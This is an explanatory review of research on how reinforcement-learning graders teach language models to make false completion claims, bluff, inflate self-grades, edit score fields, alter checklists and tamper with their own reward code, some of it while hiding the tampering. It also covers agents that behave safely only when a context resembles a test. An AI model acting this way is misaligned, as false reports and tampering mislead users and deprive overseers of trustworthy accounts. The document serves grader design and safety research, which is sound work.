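# Which features of reinforcement-learning environments teach AI models to deceive

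## How can a training environment teach a model to deceive?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces how its use has spread. Early work applied it to summarising and following instructions, with scores from a second model that had learned human preferences. Later work applied it to mathematics and reasoning, and then to agents, which are models that use tools over many steps.

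This kind of training uses large numbers of tasks. For a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that build these tasks. Each task is part of an environment, which also includes tools, limits and a grader that scores the model's attempts. In one of their examples, the model edits code in a software repository with a failing test suite, and the grader runs the tests. In another, the model makes a pivot table in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader compares it with a reference solution. Interviewees consistently said the most important quality of an environment is that a model should not be able to get a high score without solving the task.

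That is hard to guarantee, because a grader checks only part of what happened. In some environments, a model can pass either by doing the work or by falsely reporting that it did.

### From one attempt to a habit

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents. In one case, an airline agent tells a customer that the reservation is up to date and that a $686 refund has gone to the card, but the database has no record of it. Advani's data come from public benchmarks of finished models, not from training. But a benchmark has the same parts as a training environment, so the case also shows what training on such a task would do.

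An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the reward. In a customer-service task, the prompt contains the customer's request. The model writes text, including tool calls that look up the booking or issue the refund. The tools' replies are added to the model's context, which is the text it can read while it works. The episode ends with a closing message, and the grader returns a number. In the customer-service benchmark that Advani used, this number is 1 if the final state of the environment matches what the task demands and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of what the closing message said.

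Training then uses the reward to change the model. The literature calls a language model a policy because it assigns probabilities to what to write next, and an update shifts those probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced a common method for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to one prompt, scores each of them and averages the scores. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely, with larger changes for scores further from the average. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, used GRPO to train the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its version also divides each answer's distance from the average by the spread of the group's scores, and it limits how far the model moves in one step. One of the models trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question.

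GRPO trains a model only on differences in score between attempts at the same task. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing, which is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. As DeepSeek ran it, GRPO also gives each answer a single score that applies to all its parts. Training therefore reinforces or discourages a closing sentence along with the rest of the answer, whether or not that sentence is true.

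Suppose a model attempts the refund sixteen times. In four attempts it issues the refund and reports it. In six it issues nothing but reports a refund anyway, and in the other six it admits that it could not issue one. The database check gives the four successful attempts a score of 1 and the other twelve a score of 0, so the average is 0.25. The successful attempts are 0.75 above the average, and the other twelve are 0.25 below it. The check therefore discourages the honest admission exactly as much as the false report.

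If the database check is replaced with a grader that reads only the closing message and gives 1 to any message that reports a refund, ten attempts score 1 and the average is 0.625. Training then makes all ten more likely, including the six false reports, and makes the six admissions less likely. Because the grader gives true and false reports the same score, after enough steps we should expect the model to report refunds whether or not it has made them.

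For general requests, outside mathematics and code, DeepSeek trained a reward model that judged helpfulness from the final summary alone, so as to interfere less with the reasoning before it. Because DeepSeek had seen models game such learned graders, it kept them away from its reasoning tasks and, in the last stage of training, used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. The general requests involved no database that could contradict the summary, so DeepSeek's training is a precedent for the grader but not for the false refund. Advani's study is closer to the refund case, because its language-model judges rated runs with a confident closing message as more complete than runs that ended in an admission, whatever had happened.

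### The same sentence, true, mistaken or fabricated

"Your refund has been processed" may simply be true. The agent called the refund tool, the tool confirmed, and the database shows the payment.

The sentence may also be an honest mistake. The agent may have called the tool and received a confirmation before the payment system dropped the transaction. The sentence is then a false completion claim, a report that work was done when the environment's state shows it was not. But a careful human clerk with the same log would have told the customer the same thing.

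The log may instead contain no refund call, or one that returned an error. The sentence is then a fabricated completion claim, meaning a false completion claim that the model's own record of its actions contradicts or doesn't support. Some cases are borderline. For example, an agent might enter the wrong booking number, receive a confirmation for somebody else's refund and pass it on. The record contradicts the agent's claim, but a reader would have to compare the booking numbers to notice.

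In a small test, Advani had the language model GPT-4o rewrite 50 closing messages in which an agent had admitted failure, turning them into confident reports of success while leaving the tool calls unchanged. In one original message, the agent explained that the refund needed manual approval and that it would transfer the customer to a person. In the rewritten version, the refund had gone through and the credit would arrive in three to five business days. Changing the wording alone reversed the verdict of each of two language-model judges in 11 of 45 cases.

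Advani's category, "false success", is closer to the false completion claim than to the fabricated one. The customer service labels come from word patterns in the closing messages of runs that failed the state check. A human reader checked 100 of the runs with this label and agreed with it in 92. This is good evidence that the reports were false, but someone has to read the log to distinguish agents that a tool misled from agents that had no grounds for the claim.

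A model overclaims when it reports doing more work or checking than it did, even if the work it did is sound. For example, an agent that opens half the files in a folder and reports a full review has overclaimed, though every defect it lists may be real.

### Does deception need intent?

Here, learned deception means a habit of producing false beliefs that persists because training rewarded it. This definition doesn't depend on the model's intentions. It follows the functional approach of *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji et al., 2025), which draws on the study of animal signals. A harmless insect with a wasp's colours benefits when birds avoid it, and a biologist can call the colouring deceptive without any view on the insect's mind. *AI Deception* calls a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's and acts reasonably on it, and if that action benefits or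 could benefit the sender.

This definition needs two adjustments for a model in training. First, the benefit and the false belief can come from different places. In the refund case, the grader supplies the reward, and it may be a ten-line program with no beliefs. The false belief arises later, in a customer who reads the same sentence and stops asking for the money. Second, the definition still relies on a mental state, because it compares the receiver's belief with the sender's. For an agent with a log, the log can be used in place of the sender's belief.

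Many philosophers would reject the whole approach. On the traditional account, deceiving somebody means trying to make them believe something false, so a system that doesn't try to do anything can't deceive. What looks like deception would then be error or hallucination, which is fluent content that the source material or the facts don't support. Chen and colleagues also discuss a third label, "bullshit", for output produced without regard for the truth. If one of these labels is right, calling the behavior deception overstates the problem and may lead to the wrong remedy, since the usual treatment for hallucination is better data and better calibration.

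In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and compared their final reports with the logs of their tool calls. An agent overclaims if it reports a full reading when at least one of the files in question was never touched, a criterion that "requires no inference about intent". The test is lenient, since a file counts as touched if even one line that occurs nowhere else reached the model's context, and all the files together fit within what each model can read at once. Overclaiming differs from hallucination because a model that invents a citation may have no access to the real one, whereas the agent in a file review contradicts tool records in its own context.

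A contradiction between a model's claim and its log shows that the model had the relevant information, but not that reward produced the claim, since the model may have lost track of a long log. Chen and colleagues propose three signs of a learned strategy: the false signal becomes more frequent as the reward for it increases, it recurs in similar situations and strengthens over time, and experiments show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. The first sign is the easiest to test. Researchers can train copies of the same model on the same tasks, vary only the grader's reward for a false report, and count the false reports.

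Intent may still matter for other purposes. Chen and colleagues consider it where a model's written reasoning suggests deliberate manipulation, though they add that such reasoning is an uncertain guide to what drives a model. In the reasoning that Advani read, the model with the highest rate of false success on the customer-service benchmark argued that the requested action should have succeeded, did not check whether it had, and told the customer it was done. This is hard to classify as either a lie or an innocent mistake. A definition that requires a plan to mislead would probably exclude it, even though the customer would still not have the refund.

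### Reward hacking is something else

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. It often comes with deception, but each can occur alone.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that a coding model may look up future commits, which are later versions of the repository where human developers have already fixed the bug. If the model copies the fix, the tests pass, and a report that the bug is fixed would be true. The designer wanted the model to learn debugging and has rewarded copying instead, but nobody has a false belief about the code.

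In poker, by contrast, a program can learn to deceive from a reward that is exactly what the designer intended. Programs that play Texas Hold'em have misled human opponents by betting as if a weak hand were strong, and they profit from the false belief. The designer wanted the program to win, and the rules allow misdirection.

When the grader reads only the closing message, the refund agent both exploits a flaw in the reward and deceives. The designer meant to reward the agent for issuing refunds, but the grader rewards it for falsely saying it issued them.

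### Where the pressure comes from

Several features of a training environment can cause it to reward false reports. The most direct is a reward that depends on the model's own report, as when the model marks a refund as issued and the grader relies on that mark. The real outcome may also go unobserved or come too late to affect the score, as when a refund fails a week after the episode ends. Tests may cover only part of the task, or the model may be able to read them, so it can satisfy the tests and leave the rest undone. A language-model judge may treat a confident tone as evidence that the task is complete. Some tasks are impossible, for instance because the refund tool is broken, and if the grader gives no credit for a reply such as "I could not do this", a false claim is the only response that might earn a reward.

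None of these features makes deception certain. Much depends on how often the model would succeed if it tried honestly, because a bluff (a wrong answer that earns reward because the grader cannot check it) competes with honest attempts in the same group. According to Bottman and Oblomkov's *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the bluff wins, to a first approximation, when its guaranteed reward exceeds the reward for a successful honest attempt multiplied by the chance of success.

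## When does a bluff pay better than an honest attempt?

One failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, but no number of passed tests shows that it is right. Bottman and Oblomkov built a training task on this asymmetry. A language model reads a short Python function with its specification and answers either "buggy" or "correct". If it answers "buggy", it must also give a call on which the function fails, and the grader runs that call on both the function and a reference version. If it answers "correct", it doesn't have to give anything else, and the grader checks nothing.

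One function in the set should return a chosen term of an arithmetic progression, but a wrong constant makes it return the previous term. Asked for the fifth term of the progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it returns 7 instead of 9. Half of the training items have a planted bug like this one, and the other half are sound. Every planted bug fails a hidden test, so the grader could have caught each false "correct" by running those tests. Bottman and Oblomkov left that check out on purpose, so that each buggy function stands in for a bug that an ordinary test suite misses.

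The model earns a reward of b for answering "correct" on any function. For answering "buggy", it earns r if its counterexample works and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work on buggy functions. On a buggy function, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns pr on average.

### The baseline rule

In GRPO, an answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the average of its group. Suppose a group has n answers to one buggy function, of which k are bluffs and n − k are attempts. The group's expected average reward is

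(kb + (n − k)pr) / n

Subtracting this from b gives the expected advantage of a bluff, and subtracting it from pr gives that of an attempt:

- bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

The mixture of answers affects the size of these numbers but not their signs, which depend only on whether b or pr is larger. Training should therefore favour the honest attempt when pr is larger and the bluff when b is larger.

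Suppose a group of eight answers contains four bluffs, which each earn b = 0.30, and four honest attempts at a counterexample, of which three work (p = 0.75). A working counterexample earns r and a failed one earns nothing. If r is 0.32, then pr/b is 0.8, so a bluff earns more on average than an attempt, and the group's average reward is 0.27. If r is 0.60, then pr/b is 1.5, so an attempt earns more, and the group's average is 0.375.

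| Answer | Number in group | Advantage, r = 0.32 | Advantage, r = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" (the bluff) | 4 | +0.03 each | −0.075 each |
| "Buggy", counterexample works | 3 | +0.05 each | +0.225 each |
| "Buggy", counterexample fails | 1 | −0.27 | −0.375 |
| Sum over the four "buggy" answers | 4 | −0.12 | +0.30 |

A working counterexample gets more reward than a bluff at both values of r. But at r = 0.32, the single failure lowers the probability of a "buggy" answer more than the three successes raise it, so the model becomes less likely to answer "buggy" at all. The rule describes the average over many groups, and individual groups vary. If all four counterexamples work at r = 0.32, for example, that group slightly reinforces the attempts.

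The arithmetic depends on whether the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation (the spread of its rewards). Bottman and Oblomkov used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out this division and is otherwise identical, according to Bay and Yearick (2026) in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

Dividing by the spread of a group's rewards can move the threshold. At r = 0.32, a group whose four counterexamples all work contains only the rewards 0.30 and 0.32. Without the division, this group's push towards attempts is a third as strong as the opposite push from a group with one failure. With the division, it is more than three times as strong, because its rewards are so close together. Averaged over the possible outcomes of four attempts, the division favours honesty in this example even though pr/b is only 0.8. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that the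 division would lower the threshold for one of their own models to the point where r equals b, but they did not test this by training with it.

Other researchers have reached versions of the rule by different routes. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied rewards that combine credit for a correct answer with credit for something easier, such as brevity. If the two credits are equal and no answer earns both, then r = b, so pr/b equals p, which is below 1 for any model that sometimes fails. In a simplified setting with three possible actions, they proved that GRPO settles on the more reliable credit wherever it starts. After training on such a combined reward, a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) answered a question about the remainder of a large division with a bare "1", when the correct answer was 4. Giving brevity less weight was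 safe for a model of one size but failed for another, as we should expect if the threshold depends on p.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed graders that make random mistakes and found that training makes a model worse once the grader is more likely to accept a bad answer than a good one. The bluff in the code task is in effect a bad answer that the grader always accepts, with b subtracted from the payoff.

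### Seven tests of the rule

Most of Bottman and Oblomkov's evidence comes from logic puzzles written in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. The model has to decide whether a goal follows from the facts, and can answer "derivable" with a proof or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A program can check both answers exactly, so the researchers had to introduce the flaw themselves, by giving a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" even without a valid proof. An unproved "derivable" therefore corresponds to an unchecked "correct".

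Four of the seven conditions use these puzzles, with proofs two or three levels deep. The model has 3 billion parameters and had already trained on solved examples. At each depth, the researchers used it both as it was and after further reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers with valid evidence, which they call sharpening. Sharpening raised p from 0.77 to 0.86 on two-level puzzles and from 0.66 to 0.77 on three-level ones, and the model stayed 90–99.5% honest throughout. Two more conditions use the code task, with two different models. The seventh uses grade-school mathematics and gives the guaranteed reward for "I don't know", so collapse there means giving up on problems the model can solve.

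Honesty is the share of buggy functions the model calls buggy, or of underivable puzzles it calls underivable, when it gives its most probable answer. A run survives if honesty ends at 60% or more and collapses if honesty ends at 20% or less.

In all seven conditions, no run collapsed when pr/b was above 1, with p measured before reinforcement learning began. In six of them, the researchers also found a lower ratio at which every run collapsed, which gives a range for the threshold. Four of these ranges include 1. The other two are slightly below it, at 0.80–0.95 for two-level puzzles and 0.78–0.94 for mathematics.

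The brackets are loose, though. For both code models the bracket runs from 0.95 to 2.0, so a threshold of 1.8 would also fit, and most of the endpoints rest on a single run each. A tighter test changed p within one model and kept the rewards fixed. With r at 1.39 times b, the three-level model had a pr/b of 0.92 and survived in none of three runs. After sharpening, the same rewards gave it a pr/b of 1.07, and it survived in all three. However, sharpening had also taught the model to recognise derivable puzzles reliably, which matters as well.

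### Why honesty can be a race

The rule treats the success rate p as fixed, but a checker that rewards only working counterexamples also teaches the model to write better ones. In the group of eight with r = 0.32, each working counterexample gained 0.05 and the failed one lost 0.27. Training on such groups makes attempts rarer but more accurate. Honesty recovers if p passes b/r before the model stops making attempts, but not otherwise.

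On two-level puzzles with pr/b starting at 0.95, the model's initial success rate was 0.77, and it needed about 0.81 for honest attempts to earn as much reward as bluffs. Honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs, then recovered to 68–85% after 160 steps, when the success rate had reached 0.86 or 0.87. With pr/b starting at 0.80, the model would have needed a success rate of about 0.97, and honesty collapsed in every run.

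To show that better attempts caused the recoveries, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control they call the lottery. It gives an honest verdict the reward r with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate, whether or not the evidence is valid. At the start, the lottery and the checker have the same expected reward, so the baseline rule predicts the same outcome for both. But the lottery gives the model no reason to improve. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived, two ended in between and two collapsed.

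Success rates could also rise because the model stops attempting the puzzles it finds hard. To check this, the researchers compared the success rate of late attempts with the starting model's success rate on the same puzzles. In the checked runs at 0.95, late attempts were valid about 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's attempts overall. About 11 of those points came from improvement and one from the choice of puzzles.

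Just below the threshold, the outcome of a single run is partly luck. At 0.93, one of two checked runs survived, though the two looked alike for the first 30 steps. The researchers built a simulation of the race and fitted it only to runs at other ratios. The estimated chance of a run surviving at 0.93 was 15% or 59%, depending on how the simulation represented the update. They then fitted the same simulation to three-level puzzles and, before the runs at 0.92 had finished, recorded its forecast that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived, but they ended 20–47% honest, compared with 0–0.2% under the lottery.

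Once a model has collapsed to almost never giving the honest verdict, the change is hard to reverse, because the training signal on each item is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability of the honest verdict. This factor is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and about 0.01 when it gives the honest verdict once in a hundred answers. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a more general version, in which the signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left on outcomes other than the dominant one.

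Arora and colleagues also saw this in a maze, where a small network could look for the goal or walk to an easily reached safe square. When the reward was 0.4 for the safe square and 1 for the goal, the network learned within a few updates to take the safe option every time and stopped solving mazes. Useful behaviour appeared when the safe reward was below the network's success rate, which is the same comparison of b with pr. They wanted the network to take the safe option when it couldn't reach the goal, but in the code task the safe option is a false statement.

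### The pull of functions that really are correct

Half of the functions in the code task are sound. On those, "correct" is the right answer and earns b, while "buggy" always earns 0, so training on them teaches the model to answer "correct". Because the same parameters produce its verdicts on buggy functions, this training also makes the model somewhat more likely to call those correct.

In a run with pr/b at 1.25, b is 0.30 and pr is about 0.375. On a buggy function, the honest verdict beats the bluff by 0.075 on average. On a sound function, "correct" beats "buggy" by 0.30, four times as much. If the model doesn't yet separate the two kinds of function well, the second push can overwhelm the first. Bottman and Oblomkov showed that, to a first approximation, an update makes the model more honest on buggy functions exactly when

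p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W<sub>o</sub> × c) / (W<sub>t</sub> × b)

The quantity κ (kappa) is the pull from sound functions, measured against the push that buggy functions exert. Its parts are as follows.

- W<sub>o</sub> is the sum of h(1 − h) over the sound functions, and W<sub>t</sub> is the same sum over the buggy ones. A function on which the model is evenly split adds 0.25, and one that always draws the same verdict adds nothing. The sums therefore measure how much of each kind is still undecided.
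- c is how much less the wrong verdict earns than the right one on a sound function. In the code task c equals b, so the two cancel.
- s is the coupling. It measures how far training on sound functions moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to how far training on other buggy functions moves it. It is 0 if the two kinds are independent and 1 if an update moves every verdict alike.
- p̃ is the success rate averaged over buggy functions, with more weight on the undecided ones.

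The researchers estimated s from the model's gradients, which give the direction each item would move the parameters. For one of the code models, s was 0.89 and W<sub>o</sub>/W<sub>t</sub> was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. Honesty would rise from the first update only if pr/b, where p is the plain success rate, exceeded about 2.1.

Honest attempts can survive even when pr/b starts below 2.1. As training goes on, the model learns to call sound functions correct nearly every time, so W<sub>o</sub> and κ shrink until all that matters is whether pr/b is above 1. A run that starts with pr/b between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore bluff more at first and then recover, provided the model keeps making honest attempts. The table gives the results for the same code model, which before reinforcement learning called 66% of buggy functions buggy and 80% of sound ones correct.

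| pr/b | Buggy functions called buggy, step 10 | Buggy functions called buggy, step 100 | Sound functions called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

At 1.25, honesty dipped so far that by step 30 the model called none of the buggy functions buggy, and it was still recovering when training stopped at step 100. The first 40 steps alone would have suggested that this reward teaches bluffing. On two-level puzzles at 1.07 and 1.25, honesty dipped much less, from 99% to between 84% and 94%, and then recovered to 94–98%.

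Removing the sound functions from training should remove the dip, and it did in the only such run at 1.25. The model called 92% of buggy functions buggy at step 10 and all of them at step 20. But training no longer rewarded it for recognising sound functions, and by step 30 it called all of those buggy too.

### Paying too much for the honest verdict

A larger r can hurt, although the baseline rule suggests that it can only help. Because the coupling works in both directions, training the model strongly towards "buggy" on buggy functions also makes it more likely to answer "buggy" on sound ones. Training on the sound functions' own groups counteracts this, since a false "buggy" earns nothing there. Above a certain ratio, the first effect is stronger, and the model starts to report bugs that don't exist.

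Bottman and Oblomkov used couplings measured before training to estimate this ceiling at a pr/b of about 2.15–2.2 for both code models. At 2.0, both models called sound functions correct about as often after 100 steps of reinforcement learning as before it. At 3.0, that rate fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. These are single runs at two ratios, so they show that the harm begins somewhere between 2 and 3 but don't closely test the 2.15–2.2 estimate.

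On code, honesty rises from the start at a ratio of about 2.1, and the ceiling is only just above that, so almost no ratio avoids the early dip without also teaching false alarms. On two-level puzzles, the gap between right and wrong verdicts on derivable puzzles is larger, which puts the estimated ceiling near 4. The researchers tried only ratios below that, and false alarms barely rose.

### Generous, then cut

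A model that has trained for a while on high rewards has a higher success rate and few undecided sound items, so it should tolerate a reward that would have made it collapse at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov turned this into a schedule that trains the model under the checker with pr/b well above 1, then cuts r once the success rate has risen enough to keep the ratio above 1 at the lower reward.

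They trained the two-level model for 100 steps with pr/b at 3.0, then cut r to the level that had given the starting model a ratio of 0.95. The model's success rate had risen to 0.87, so the true ratio after the cut was 1.06. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for the next 100 steps, whereas it dipped sharply in every run trained with r at this level from the start. On three-level puzzles, they used sharpening as the generous phase. In three runs, the sharpened model stayed at least 67% honest at a payment under which the unsharpened model's honesty had fallen to 4–15%.

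A generous phase under the lottery helped less. It left the success rate at 0.76, and after the same cut honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. Honesty recovered even though that run started with a ratio of 0.93, so waiting until the ratio is safely above 1 may be unnecessary.

### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that calls every puzzle derivable might have lost the ability to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones, in which case its false answers would be errors rather than bluffs. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted it to the two-level model before reinforcement learning, when it could separate the two kinds of puzzle with 99% accuracy, and then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

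The collapse changed the models' verdicts, but the models still distinguished internally between derivable and underivable puzzles. The probe still scored a random derivable puzzle higher than a random underivable one 92–99% of the time. Scores for underivable puzzles had risen, though, so at the original cutoff the probe also called 55–98% of them derivable.

This matters for Chen and colleagues' definition of deception, which compares a receiver's belief with the sender's. A model that answers in one step leaves no log of tool calls to use as a proxy for its belief, but a probe might serve instead. A probe is weaker evidence than a log because it shows that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it when it answers.

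### What it would take to apply the rule

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for 30 to 200 steps. All but the mathematics model had first trained on worked examples of the task, and every code result comes from a single run. The analysis treats each answer as a choice between two verdicts, made at the start. In the code task the researchers chose b themselves, whereas in ordinary training nobody sets the reward for bluffing directly, and it depends on how often the grader misses a false report.

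Developers can still measure the reward for bluffing. The derivation uses only expected rewards, so b can stand for the average reward for a false report. Suppose a test suite gives a reward of 1 for any fix that passes, and 40% of broken fixes pass. Falsely claiming to have fixed the bug then earns 0.4 on average, so an honest attempt earns more only if the model succeeds more than 40% of the time. To estimate the 40%, a developer would need to check a sample of attempts more strictly, for example by running extra tests or having a person read the logs.

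The developer would also need the model's success rate on each kind of task, not just the average. If half the tasks are easy coding problems and half are nearly impossible, the average may be high enough to favor honest attempts, even though a bluff earns more reward on the hard half. Training on some problems also affects how the model handles others. Under the harshest penalty for wrong answers, the mathematics model ended up saying "I don't know" even to problems it had solved in all eight of its earlier samples.

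Kappa would be harder to estimate, because a developer would have to know on which tasks the unchecked claim is true and compare gradients between those tasks and the rest. In a mix of agent tasks, the shared claim would be something like "the task is done", which is true in many episodes. It seems plausible that these truthful reports strengthen the habit of reporting success in general. Bottman and Oblomkov measured the coupling only within one kind of task at a time, so we don't know how strong it is between, say, coding and customer service. All of these quantities change as the model learns, so a developer would have to repeat the measurements during training.

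There is some evidence that developers can predict before training whether a grader will suppress cheating. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained models on programming problems and number puzzles, starting from checkpoints where about a quarter of the answers already cheated the grader. They used a fixed sample of answers from each checkpoint to calculate whether GRPO would on balance reward or punish cheating, and how strongly. The direction correctly predicted whether training would suppress cheating in 33 of 39 runs. The strength was a poor guide, since one scheme for allocating extra checks looked better on the fixed samples but did worse in training. A developer could use such a measurement to reject a bad grader, but not to rank several acceptable ones.

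The code task also makes the model choose between bluffing and attempting the work, a choice many agents don't face. The refund agent can attempt the refund, see an error message and then report success. If the grader reads only the report, the agent's alternative to bluffing is admitting failure instead of doing honest work, so p no longer matters and any positive reward for the false report is enough to favor bluffing.

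## What happens when a model's own report sets its reward?

Suppose the refund agent ends each episode by filling in a field labelled "refund issued", and the grader gives 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". This grader has the same flaw as one that reads only the closing message. So do graders that count the boxes the model ticked on a checklist or rely on the mark out of ten that the model gave its own answer.

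An agent that fills in the field truthfully earns an average reward equal to its success rate, p, while an agent that always writes "yes" earns 1. False reporting therefore gains an average of 1 − p per episode, which is largest on the tasks the agent usually fails. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code task, a model that got better at finding bugs could reach a point where it no longer needed to bluff. Here, getting better at the task can't make honest reporting earn more than always writing "yes", because even an agent that never fails earns only 1.

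*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the best policy in a task with many steps is to wirehead at every step, which means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The proof assumes that a tampering action is always available and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most some amount r<sub>task</sub> below 1. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, an agent that always tampers earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent can earn. An agent that works honestly for one step loses at least 1 − r<sub>task</sub> at that step and can't make it up later, because no later step can yield more than 1. The proof doesn't show that training will find this policy, and its assumptions leave out audits and penalties.

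### What happens to the work

Africa and Ting then trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In two conditions, the model graded its own answers. Its grade was its reward in the first, while an external measure set the reward in the second. Any extra grade inflation in the first condition must come from the link between grade and reward.

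When the Llama model graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Training on the external measure gave an accuracy of about 0.20. Accuracy is measured by word overlap with a reference summary, so even a good summary scores well below 1. The average self-grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. The reward thus accounts for perhaps 0.37 of the 0.92 gap, and the rest is overconfidence that the models showed anyway.

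On film reviews the gap was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks increase a model's incentive to give itself top marks early in training. They may be right, but their measure can't settle the question, because a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can overstate its accuracy by at most 0.2.

The Mistral model still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. A model can grade itself falsely and still do good work, because the reward applies to the answer and the grade together. If its better answers tend to get higher grades, training reinforces those answers, so a roughly honest self-grade carries useful information. Once the model gives every answer the same grade, training no longer favors better answers, and their quality may drift in either direction.

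### Why developers ask for self-reports anyway

Having a model grade its own work takes only a few more words of output, whereas an independent check may need a person, a reference answer or a simulated database. Africa and Ting point to Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own outputs to produce training data, and to self-refinement, in which a model revises its drafts using its own assessment. For some work, no independent check is practical. For example, the only way to know whether a research agent considered the obvious objections may be to read everything it wrote.

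A model's account can also contain information that its finished work doesn't. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated on tests that conflicted with the specification. In 454 of them, two judges agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning. What the agents then told the user varied widely by model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports a weaker version of this pattern in machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. In 404 of 681 reward-hacked runs, the agent identified a specific shortcut or questioned the method in its own writing, and in 291 it identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. Both studies tested finished models, so they don't show what training taught, but they suggest that the agents often knew enough to report honestly.

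### Rare audits and editable scores

A developer might keep the self-report and audit only some of the claims. A team from IBM Research and the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab tested this in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), using one of four "vulnerability games", training tasks with a deliberate loophole. The table follows the description in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*.

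| Game | Task | Loophole that models exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Audited self-grading | Answer a question and say whether the answer is correct | Audits are rare, so the model claims to be correct regardless |
| Reward tampering | Submit code inside a structured file | The file has a score field, which the model edits |
| Proxy metric gaming | Summarise a text | The reward counts overlapping words, so the model copies text |
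| Context-conditional compliance | Respond to harmful and harmless requests | Writing style reveals which requests resemble a test, and the model is safe only on those |

In both self-grading and score editing, a false statement about the work sets the reward. Copying a summary is also reward hacking, but it involves no false statement. The model that behaves well only in contexts that resemble tests misleads its auditors, even if it says nothing untrue.

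A little arithmetic shows why rare audits fail. Suppose an unaudited claim to be correct earns 1, an admission of error earns e, and a false claim caught by an audit costs c. If the grader audits a share q of claims, a false claim earns (1 − q) − qc on average. It beats the admission whenever

q < (1 − e) / (1 + c)

If a caught false claim carries no penalty and admitting an error earns no credit, a false claim has a higher expected reward than an admission at any audit rate below 100%. If an admission earns 0.5 and a caught false claim carries a penalty of 4, auditing a little over 10% of claims is enough to give admission the higher expected reward.

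The team trained base models, instruction-tuned models and models that write out their reasoning. According to the paper, models often learned the exploits, and in some cases their ordinary performance scores held steady or improved at the same time. A developer who tracked only those scores would have missed the change. IBM Research reports that models first gave themselves false grades by chance and that training then amplified this, whereas copying in the summary game earned reward from the start.

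The team has become more cautious about claiming that the exploits transfer. An earlier workshop version with five games, *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*, called the exploits "generalizable skills", and IBM Research's article still uses similar language. The conference paper says that they transfer in "structured but limited ways", which is the safer reading. Other models also learned the exploits through supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model that had learned them. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were more persistent than those learned by imitation.

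### The altered checklists

Anthropic had found a rare form of such transfer two years earlier. For *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), its researchers trained a model on a sequence of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first rewarded the model for echoing a user's political views. A model that had learned this would, without further training, alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look finished. Models that had also learned to alter checklists sometimes edited the code that calculated their own reward.

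The last step occurred in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those the model also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never did it in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, we would expect about 137 cases in 100,000 trials, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Training away the flattery reduced the tampering substantially but didn't eliminate it.

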